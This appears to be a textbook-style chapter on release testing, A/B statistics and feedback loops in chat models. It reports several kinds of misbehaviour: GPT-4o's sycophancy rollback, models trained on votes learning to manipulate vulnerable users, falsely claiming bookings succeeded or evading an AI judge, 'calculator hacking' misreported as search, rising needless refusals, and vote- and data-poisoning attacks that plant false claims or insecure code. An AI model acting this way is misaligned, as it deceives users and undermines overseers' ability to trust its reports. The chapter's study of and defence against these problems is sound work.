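The reward-model win rate is the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the new version's reply higher than the old version's, so 50% means no difference. If a fault gets past every check, the team can still limit the damage by rolling back, which means returning users to an earlier version. They can do this only after someone notices the fault.

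A version can pass one check and clearly fail another. Before Meta launched its characters, annotators preferred the fifth version to the fourth in 52% of comparisons. But Nie and colleagues report that needless refusals on internal prompts rose from 17% to 29% between the same two versions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

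For each update, OpenAI typically tests many small changes separately, combines them and evaluates the resulting model. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially thought that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest answer normally scores 0.3 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.12. Any one change leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.18, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.06, so training makes flattery more common.

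OpenAI found no serious problem in offline tests of the combined model, and the users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that these users were also more likely to come back each day. But no release test measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's written principles for the model included avoiding it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users rather than the well-meaning people whom flattery mostly harms.

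Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal channel to discuss sycophancy. Whichever account is right, the company gave favourable numbers from users more weight than the unease of a few experts, and later called this the wrong decision.

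The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), which quickly reduced the worst effects. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, and this took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

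The rollback did not fully solve the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the restored version, from late March, was one of the versions that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A team should therefore keep more than one earlier version ready and run any new test on those versions too.

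After a rollback, the faulty version's conversations remain in the logs. If users gave its flattering answers a thumbs-up, a reward model trained on those ratings will learn to reward flattery again. The team can use the checkpoint recorded with each answer to find these conversations and keep them out of the next round until someone has reviewed them.

### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI's two explanations contained a long list of promised changes. Its later publications show that it carried out several of them.

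| Promise | Carried out? |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | Yes, by August 2025 |
| Improve offline tests and A/B tests | Yes |
| Let users choose between default personalities | Yes, by November 2025 |
| Announce even subtle updates and their known limitations | Partly |
| Let volunteers try some versions early | Partly |
| Block releases because of behaviour such as sycophancy, even when A/B results are good | Partly |
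| Give hands-on testing more weight | Outsiders cannot tell |
| Give long-term satisfaction more weight in training | Outsiders cannot tell |

The clearest evidence concerns sycophancy tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, on a fixed set of realistic conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same scorer produced the test results, they may overstate the improvement.

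The evidence on blocking releases is weaker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that can block even internal use of a model, but OpenAI introduced them because of the model's hacking ability and an earlier security incident, so they do not show that the company would hold back a chat model for flattering people. The safety chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has sections on disallowed content, images and mental health, but none on sycophancy. The mental health tests do cover some related harms. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI added tests in which simulated users hold long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

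OpenAI has also become more open about small updates. Its safety report for GPT-5.3 Instant (OpenAI, 2026) gives the exact date of the version tested. Such reports can come late, however. The *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) appeared on 27 October and assessed an update that users had received on 3 October. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) mentions feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before release, which is useful but is not the same as letting ordinary users volunteer.

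### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's biggest improvement to its offline testing is the method described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The team takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. Another model then searches the replacements for bad behaviour and counts how often each kind occurs. After release, the team repeats the count on real traffic to see whether the first count was an accurate forecast.

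Replaying conversations tests the new model on whatever users ask, including things a test writer may not have thought of. The model is also less likely than in ordinary tests to behave differently because it recognises a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real conversations, but nearly 100% of conversations from traditional tests.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked the forecasts for several GPT-5 models. When the rate of a bad behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests, which are built from difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming nothing had changed since the previous model.

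The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and presents this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which engineers may be able to fix.

Two other limits matter more for feedback loops. The method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. It also generates only one reply per conversation, so it would probably detect flattery in a single reply, but not how a flattering model affects someone who talks to it every day for a month.

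### Version 12 and the win-rate ceiling

Meta's version V12 failed after getting the best reward-model score of any version. The table shows win rates on prompts from ordinary users and from internal testers, alongside the change in engagement depth in the A/B test.

| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | +3.5% |
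| V9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.4% |
| V10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +3.8% |
| V11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +18.2% |
| V12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | −2.9% |
| V13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +19.4% |
| V14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +11.2% |
| V15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +5.0% |

V12 won 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic, where the reward model scored the old version higher more often. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had fitted the policy too closely to the user prompts and pushed it towards answers that the reward model could not score reliably. Depth fell by only slightly more than its margin of error, but breadth did not improve either.

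A second reward model, which reads both replies together, also preferred V12 on user traffic (in 66.8% of comparisons), so adding another reward model would not have exposed the problem. The useful warning came from a different set of prompts.

After this failure, the team set a ceiling of 65% for the win rate, with 60% as the ideal. An unusually high score is suspicious because real improvements between versions are usually small. In six comparisons before launch, annotators preferred the newer version only 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, while the reward model gave it a win rate of 53.6% to 57.6%, so the reward model was already overestimating modest gains. A jump to 70.7% could reflect a breakthrough, but it is more likely that the overestimate has grown.

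Statisticians know a general version of this as Twyman's law, which says that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) applies it to a published test of two web pages. Of 82 visitors to the first page, 3 did what the company wanted, compared with 12 of 75 visitors to the second. The rate was 337% higher on the second page, and the difference passes the usual significance test. The three researchers did not believe the result because they had worked with tens of thousands of A/B tests and had never seen a gain close to that size.

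Meta's ceiling should not automatically block a version. Nie and colleagues write that V13 to V15 stayed within it, but they report 68.1% for V14, and V11 was also above it at 66.5%. A strict rule would have blocked both V11 and V14, which raised engagement substantially. The gap between the two win rates distinguishes V12 more clearly, at 27 points compared with at most 11 for any other version. One failure is not enough to set either threshold precisely, so a team should treat a high score or a large gap as a reason to read the answers before going further.

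### How many users an A/B test needs

In an A/B test, the two groups (or arms) differ slightly by chance even if the versions are equally good. The smaller the real difference, the more users the team needs to detect it. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) give a common rule of thumb:

users per arm ≈ 16 × variance / difference²

The rule assumes that the team accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. To meet both conditions, the real difference must be about 2.8 times the typical random error in the comparison. The square of that error is 2 × variance / users per arm, so the 16 in the rule is 2.8² × 2, or 15.7, rounded up.

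For a yes-or-no outcome, the variance is p × (1 − p), where p is the share of users for whom the answer is yes.

| Change to detect | Variance | Difference | Users per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who return rises from 50% to 51% | 0.25 | 0.01 | 40,000 |
| Share who return rises from 50% to 50.5% | 0.25 | 0.005 | 160,000 |
| Share who react rises from 0.1% to 0.11% | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 1.6 million |

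Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many users. Rare reactions need very large tests because a 10% rise in something that happens once in a thousand cases is a change of only 0.01 percentage points. This is why Meta's test of love reactions, with about a million messages per version, barely confirmed a gain of 9.7%.

A cooking assistant with 2,000 users could put 1,000 in each arm and detect a change of about 6 percentage points. A team with so few users learns more from side-by-side judgements. The multiplier in the sample-size formula falls from 16 to 8, because the team compares one win rate with a fixed 50%. About 200 comparisons are enough to detect a true win rate of 60%, but detecting 52% takes about 5,000.

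A significant result can still be a false alarm. Suppose a team tests 1,000 changes, of which 100 are real improvements, and detects 80 of them. Of the other 900, about 22 will look like significant improvements by chance. So about 22 of the 102 apparent successes, or 22%, are false. This risk is about 6% if a third of the changes are real improvements, according to the formula Kohavi and colleagues use. The risk also rises when a team tries many variants or measures and reports the best one.

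The team should choose its main measure and the length of the test in advance, because if it checks the results every day and stops as soon as the new version is ahead, it will often mistake chance for a real improvement. The length of the test also affects precision, as *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) points out, so the team has to plan both the number of users and the number of days. Whole weeks are best, since people use many products differently at weekends.

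### Why a huge short test misses slow harms

Adding users to a test reduces random error, but it does not show what happens after the test ends. If a model's bad advice typically causes trouble after two months, a one-week test will miss that trouble whether it includes ten thousand people or ten million. The staged release of the GPT-4o update reached everyone within two days, so it could not reveal slow effects either.

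Usage can also rise because of the harm, as when a person becomes dependent on a chatbot. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research in which OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 others for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this does not prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, but a team still cannot assume that more use is good for people.

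Averages also hide serious harm to a small group. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. By the rule above, detecting a 10% rise in that rate would take about 2.3 million users per arm. The rise would barely change the usual engagement measures, so someone would have to look for the signs in users' conversations.

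Small changes can also add up unnoticed over many rounds, because each A/B test normally compares a new version with the previous one. If every version flatters users 3% more often than the last, no single test is likely to raise concern, but after ten versions flattery is 34% more common. A team can detect this by running the same sycophancy test on the newest version and on one from a year earlier.

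To look for harms that emerge slowly in live use, the team can also keep a random 1% of users on an older version for several months, while still giving them urgent safety fixes. It can then compare the two groups' complaints, cancellations and survey answers about whether the product has been good for them. The survey should include people who have stopped using the product, because they may have left because of these harms.

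### A release rule

A small team could adopt the following rule, writing down the exact limits before it sees any results. It does not release a version if any of these is true:

1. The version fails a safety test that the current version passes.
2. A named fault, such as sycophancy or needless refusals, is more common than the agreed limit.
3. The reward-model win rate is above 65%, or the win rates on two sets of prompts differ by more than 15 points, and nobody has yet read a sample of the answers and explained why.
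4. Two expert testers independently report the same problem, and the team has not yet measured it.
5. The A/B test has not run for its planned length, or complaints rose significantly during it.

Nobody may overrule the first criterion. One named person may overrule the other criteria by giving written reasons that the whole team can read. This person should not be responsible for usage targets. A good A/B result is not a sufficient reason, because OpenAI had one in April 2025 for a GPT-4o update that it then rolled back for sycophancy.

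The team releases the version to 1% of users, then 10%, then 50%, and then everyone, with at least two days at each stage. It rolls the version back if it confirms a severe safety failure, if a named fault exceeds its limit in a daily sample of live conversations, or if complaints about one behaviour double and a reviewer finds that behaviour in the logs. Whoever is on duty can order a rollback without asking permission. Before releasing the version again, the team must run the full set of checks, including a new test for the fault that caused the rollback.

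## Manipulation of users by models, and of models by users

Some people give a thumbs-up to answers that harm them, so training on votes can unintentionally teach a model to manipulate them. Users can also manipulate the model by voting dishonestly, which can change the answers that other users get.

### How a model learns to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. Before this training, the model already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of the conversations. Another language model played the users and gave each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

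The researchers used a repeated form of Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single rated answers, whereas DPO needs pairs:

loss for a thumbs-up = 1 − σ(β × (r − z))

loss for a thumbs-down = 1 − σ(β × (z − r))

Here r is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for the answer to the reference model's, z is the KL divergence between the two models, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Training lowers the loss by making upvoted answers more likely than under the reference model, and downvoted ones less likely. The updated model then talked to more simulated users, and the cycle repeated until approval stopped rising.

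| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talks | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Hearing that the booking had worked | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice, such as trying smoking | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
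| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The model learned these habits within a few rounds from random variation in its own answers, without demonstrations. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful. When the researchers let a trained model reason privately before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. It often mentioned manipulating people for their own good, which a monitor might catch, but it seldom stated a harmful aim.

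Users and annotators who chat with the model reveal a great deal about themselves, which makes them easier to exploit individually than paid annotators who read finished chats. The model knows nothing about those paid annotators.

### Two users in a hundred

In those experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users in the therapy setting into two groups. "Gameable" users, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, approved when it encouraged them to do harmful things. Users described as independent did not. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the descriptions did not say that anyone was gullible, so it could use other cues.

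Such a small group is enough because the model learns from each conversation. Suppose a thumbs-up is worth 1 and a thumbs-down −1, and each group approves only of its preferred kind of answer. Giving everyone honest advice earns an average of 0.96, and telling each group what it wants to hear earns 1. The average gain is only 0.04, but in conversations with gameable users the reward rises from −1 to 1. The model can therefore learn a separate habit for a rare group if the text shows who belongs to it.

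Average scores hide this behavior because most conversations do not trigger it. Suppose 2% of conversations are with gameable users, and the model encourages harmful wishes in 90% of those and 1% of the rest. The overall rate is then 2.8%, compared with 1% on a benchmark without gameable users. The harm might even look like an improvement in an A/B test, since raising approval among gameable users from 20% to 90% raises overall approval by 1.4 points.

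On public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the trained models often scored close to the original model, even when every user in training was gameable. When 2% of users were gameable, the scores did not differ. A team therefore needs to test on conversations like those in its training data and report results separately for users who show signs of vulnerability.

### Remedies that backfired

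Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into every round. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But they improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was.

Another remedy was to have an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and veto the harmful ones before training. The researchers tried giving the judge a plain instruction, a list of principles or a five-point harm scale. They also tried using vetoed answers as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every setting.

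In the booking setting, the judge stopped the model from learning to lie that bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This was harder to detect than the lie, which a user would eventually discover. As with Composer's broken tool calls, the filter influenced what the model learned.

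In the therapy and political settings, the judge flagged most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned from borderline ones that passed. The judge often missed the problem in the booking and advice settings.

Newer models are not necessarily good judges of manipulation either. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models hidden business goals. In one example, an airline's assistant told a customer to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund, and gave the customer's tight finances as the reason. AI judges without special training recognised this kind of exploitation with at most 62% average accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Detectors trained on labelled examples reached 79%, but did worse on vulnerabilities not covered in their training. A judge screening feedback data faces a similar task, although the assistants in this study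 were following instructions rather than habits learned from votes.

### When the model cannot tell users apart

A model can single out vulnerable users only if it can recognise them. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when it can't. They used RLVER, a published method that trains models to be empathetic by rewarding them for simulated users' emotional reactions. In RLVER's standard pool of simulated users, 24.6% privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. They varied this share from 0% to 50% and tested the resulting models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

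The original model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. Training without validation-seeking users barely changed this rate, but each 10-point increase in their share raised it by 3 to 4 points. The model also endorsed more of the posters who were not at fault. It distinguished the two groups as well as before, but its threshold for endorsing a poster had fallen.

Asking for honesty hardly helped. Endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points when they asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they didn't. When the researchers instead told the model each user's goal during training, it learned to target users who sought validation, endorsing at least 96% of them whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with at-fault posters who had other goals.

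Standard tests also failed to detect the lower bar for endorsing posters. Scores on a sycophancy benchmark moved by no more than about 4 points, while endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 6 to 25 points. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, five of six usable empathetic models released by other teams also endorsed them more often than their base models did. Those models differ from their base models in several ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the user mix.

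Real products probably fall between these cases. A chatbot with a memory of past conversations may know a lot about some users and almost nothing about others. A team should therefore check for both worse treatment of recognisable groups and a gradual shift that affects everyone.

### From simulated users to real ones

These training experiments used language models to simulate users, because Williams and colleagues judged that repeatedly deploying their models to collect real feedback would be costly and could be unethical. A language model told to approve of bad advice may do so more consistently than a person would, and its description may contain clearer cues than a real conversation. The researchers admit that their advice setting is unrealistic, but argue that the results matter if even a small minority of people give such feedback. This is plausible, but it is unknown how quickly a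 model would learn from noisier votes. The conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges. Training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was unstable and did not make the models significantly more harmful, so the experiments provide little evidence about influence over months.

Other research has tested parts of the problem on people. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds of participants choosing the worse option five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated the advisers as helpful. This supports the assumption that ratings can fail to penalise manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, Britain and India. The experiments measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's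 beliefs and decisions change, including decisions with real stakes. Teams could run similar tests before release, but the tests would not measure what a model learns from people's votes.

The evidence from real products is less direct. In 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs in fewer than one in a thousand. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and the risk of distorted beliefs, values or actions was generally higher when such signs were present. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, these risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the model, its users or the people who chose to give ratings had changed.

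These figures do not show that Claude learned from feedback to target anyone, because vulnerable people may ask for validation more often. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is closer to a known case of training on votes going wrong, but it flattered users in general, which looks more like a lower threshold for flattery than like targeting.

### How one user's votes can plant a false claim

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only send prompts and vote on the answers, like any other user. The attacker gets the model to produce a false statement some of the time and upvotes it when it appears. If the developer trains on these votes, the model may repeat the statement to people who ask ordinary questions.

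The main experiments used KTO to train Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers. The attacker had voted on 200 of these, and the rest came from a public dataset used in place of ordinary feedback. After training, the researchers asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement. For an invented animal, it chose the false statement 51% to 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack, up from 5%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test did not fall meaningfully, so that test would not have revealed the attack.

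The number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share of the data. A hundred were enough to produce a significant effect, and the model still chose the false news 73% of the time when the researchers mixed the poisoned votes with 10,000 ordinary examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the poisoned votes all shift the model in the same direction, while ordinary votes mostly concern other subjects and do not counteract them.

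The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. After training on datasets of up to 5,000 examples, with up to 40% poisoned, the model answered questions about the animal and the news as it had before. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Replacing KTO with DPO also weakened the attack, which then succeeded 11% of the time in the multiple-choice test and 5% of the time in written answers.

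Coding behavior was easier to change. With 200 poisoned examples, the model wrote code with a known security flaw in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the model could already produce the insecure code, and training only had to make it do so more often. A few hundred votes from one person are therefore a realistic concern for a coding assistant. Planting a new fact that the model brings up unprompted in conversation seems much harder. Both conclusions come from experiments on small models and datasets, and a commercial product may have safeguards that the researchers could not test.

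### Poisoned comparisons over several rounds

An attacker who can add complete examples to the training data has more power than one who can only vote. In an earlier paper, *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested such an attack on two public preference datasets of the kind developers often download. They added pairs designed to make a model praise or criticise a chosen target, such as Coca Cola or refugees. The poisoned pairs made up 1% of one dataset and just under 5% of the other.

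The reward models trained on this data preferred the planted replies over the original good ones in 80% to 95% of comparisons, averaged over the targets. Their accuracy on ordinary pairs did not fall, so the usual test of a reward model would not have detected the problem.

The researchers then ran three rounds of rejection sampling, choosing the best of 32 answers to each prompt. If 5% of a model's answers praise the brand, the chance that at least one of 32 does is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. If the reward model always picks that answer, 81% of the next round's training examples will praise the brand. In the experiments, the attack counted as successful if the planted content became more common over the rounds and reached at least 10% of top-ranked answers. It succeeded for 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, target and tone. For ten of the twelve positive combinations, the planted content reached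 at least 95% of top-ranked answers. Negative messages were harder to plant, and in five cases their share stayed at 3% or below.

### Limiting and screening individual users

The simplest defence is to cap how much feedback each person can contribute. If a team accepts five votes per user in each round, someone who needs 100 poisoned votes must control 20 accounts. The team loses most of the feedback from its most active users, and the cap does little against an attacker who can create accounts easily. A cap on examples about any one topic would also help, because an attacker trying to plant one claim has to concentrate votes on it. Hillel and colleagues did not test either cap.

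In their 2022 study, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues tested screening users by their whole record. They trained a classifier on user-supplied labels to recognise offensive messages. Half of the users were honest "helpers" and half were "trolls", most of whom gave wrong labels 80% of the time. The method splits the data into parts. For each part, it trains a model on all the others and checks how often each user's labels in that part disagree with the model's predictions. It can then remove single suspicious labels, everything from suspicious users, or both.

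| What the filter removes | Error with trolls who reverse labels | Error with trolls who only label offensive messages as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Both | 12% | 28% |
| All troll examples, identified perfectly | 8% | 5% |

Removing both worked well against trolls who reversed labels, and when there were no trolls it raised the error only from 4% to 5%. Against trolls who passed off offensive messages as safe, all three filters made the results worse. The filtering model learns from the same corrupted data, so it can mistake trolls for reliable users. User-based filters also detected trolls better in a small test on 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3.

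An attacker can also hide among honest users by voting normally most of the time. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates how attentive each user is from their choices between pairs of answers, and uses that estimate to filter the data. This should help with careless clicking, but a careful attacker may look very attentive. Outlier detection, which looks for examples that differ from the rest, has a similar weakness. Baumgärtner and colleagues judged it ineffective against their attack because the poisoned replies closely resembled the originals.

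Equal limits on everyone also do not guarantee a representative result. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, showed that whoever assigns annotators to tasks can steer a model even if every label is honest. They used past labels to predict who would call which AI answers unsafe, and assigned people accordingly. Each person still judged three answers, and each answer still had three judges. In one test, the trained model called 72% of new answers unsafe, compared with 16% under neutral assignments. In another split of the same data, the figures were 5% and 0%. In a separate task, rating hazards in road videos, the steering was weaker when some assignments followed a rule that ignored past ratings, but such a rule leaves less freedom to match annotators to the subjects they know best.

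### Requiring agreement between unrelated users

A team can accept a vote only when people who usually disagree support the same answer. The social network X does something similar with Community Notes, in which volunteers write and rate corrections to posts. Its algorithm explains each rating as a sum:

rating = general average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

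If a note has a leaning of 0.8, raters with a leaning of 1 will score it 0.8 higher than its helpfulness alone would suggest, and raters with a leaning of −1 will score it 0.8 lower. The algorithm can therefore attribute high scores from only one side to shared leanings rather than to helpfulness. In its basic form, it publishes a note only if the estimated helpfulness is above 0.4 and the leaning is between −0.5 and 0.5.

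*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran X's real algorithm on simulated ratings. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, even without coordinating, no helpful note passed, so everything the algorithm published was unhelpful. Below that level, a filter removed most of the bad raters, but above it they shifted the consensus that the filter relied on. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research showing that attackers can fake agreement between opposing camps. X has responded by tightening its rating thresholds.

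Even without attackers, requiring agreement can discard most feedback and delay the rest. Between January 2021 and January 2025, X published 8.3% of submitted notes, after an average delay of 26 hours. A feedback loop that discarded nine votes in ten would need far more users, and a product like Cursor would release about five new checkpoints during such a delay. Because most chatbot answers have only one reader, a team would also have to show the same answer to several people, which raises privacy problems, or pool votes on similar answers.

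*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that, instead of averaging people's preferences during training, a team could favour an answer that would win a majority vote against each alternative. This method is harder to manipulate. It too requires several people to judge the same alternatives. The simulations of Community Notes test the general idea of requiring agreement, but they do not show how well it would protect a language model.

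### Keeping votes away from facts

A direct defence against planted facts is to check the claims in upvoted answers before training on them. Suppose 100 of 10,100 examples are poisoned, and a checker catches 90% of the poisoned ones but wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. It leaves 10 poisoned examples, a tenth of the smallest number that Hillel and colleagues found effective, and discards 500 good ones. Many of the discarded examples may contain recent or specialised facts that the checker cannot confirm, so the model could miss corrections that expert users can offer. Insecure code contains no false statement, so it needs a separate security check. Hillel and colleagues call for better defences but do not test this one.

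Another option is to keep user votes out of the reward model. Baumgärtner and colleagues simulated a related defence by having a clean reward model choose among answers from a poisoned policy. It picked few answers containing the planted message until most of the available answers contained it. They recommend taking the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the policy's fine-tuning data. Meta's character team already relies mainly on paid annotators, which costs money and gives up some of what users know about their own needs.

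A narrower rule would let votes influence tone and format but not knowledge. A team could have the model write two versions of an answer with the same facts, check that they match, and ask users which they prefer. The team could then learn whether people want shorter explanations without letting them vote on whether an invented animal exists. The facts have to be matched deliberately because ordinary votes changed factual choices and coding habits in the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments. Matched pairs would prevent much of this, but they would also prevent users from correcting a mistake that both versions share.

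## Why repeated selection narrows a model

A training loop can lose variety even when everyone votes honestly. Suppose people pick their favourites among a model's outputs, and the next version learns only from those picks. Something like this happens with the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request. Users enlarge the one they like, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures. Rejection sampling is similar, except that a reward model picks the outputs.

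In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved that in such a loop the average reward climbs towards its maximum and lower-scoring outputs gradually disappear.

### How picking favourites changes the odds

Suppose a model writes K answers to a request and a user picks one. In the version of the Bradley-Terry formula for more than two answers, the chance of picking an answer is its e^reward divided by the sum of e^reward over all K candidates. If the model gives an answer probability p, about K × p of the candidates are copies of it. With many candidates, the sum is close to K times the average e^reward. K then cancels out, and the share of picks that go to this answer is:

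new probability = old probability × e^reward / average e^reward

If the next model learns the picks perfectly, this is also the probability it gives the answer.

Suppose half of an assistant's answers are chatty and half are terse, and people who see one of each pick the chatty one two-thirds of the time. Chatty answers then have twice the e^reward of terse ones, so the odds of a chatty answer double every round, from 1:1 to 32:1 after five rounds. The table also shows what happens if people choose between only two candidates.

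| Round | Chatty share, many candidates | Chatty share, two candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 2 | 80% | 66% |
| 3 | 89% | 74% |
| 4 | 94% | 80% |
| 5 | 97% | 86% |

The change is slower with two candidates because both are often of the same kind, so the user can't choose between kinds. Either way, a fairly mild preference nearly eliminates terse answers, even though people shown one of each kind would still pick the terse one a third of the time.

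### What the theorem assumes

Ferbach and colleagues prove that each round raises the average of e^reward by at least (K − 1)/K times the variance of e^reward divided by its maximum. The average therefore stops rising only when all the remaining answers have the same reward.

The proof assumes that rewards have an upper limit and that the starting model sometimes produces answers with rewards close to that limit. It also assumes that people's preferences stay the same and that each new model exactly reproduces the distribution of selected answers, which would take unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. If the starting model gives the highest-reward answers a probability above zero, the loop converges to the starting model restricted to those answers.

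Answers that tie for best keep their original proportions, so the loop removes differences in reward but not necessarily all variety. Small differences take a long time to matter. If one answer's reward is 0.01 higher than another's, its odds relative to the other double in about 70 rounds. At Meta's pace of three to six weeks per version, that would take four to eight years.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on an image model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When a simulated user preferred planes, the model produced almost nothing else within ten rounds. In another test, the reward was a classifier's confidence about what a picture showed, whatever the class. The mix of classes still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Selecting for a quality that seems unrelated to variety can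 therefore still reduce it.

### Anchoring the loop with human data

After t rounds of selection, an answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(t × reward) and rescaled. The ideal policy under a KL penalty with weight β has the same form, with 1/β in place of t. Ferbach and colleagues point out that t rounds are equivalent to one run of reinforcement learning with β = 1/t. Five rounds correspond to a β of 0.2 and fifty to 0.02, so adding rounds has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

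One remedy is to mix the same human-written data into every round. Suppose half of each round's data are human answers, split evenly between chatty and terse, and the other half are users' picks. If the current chatty share is p, the next one is:

new share = ½ × ½ + ½ × 2p / (1 + p)

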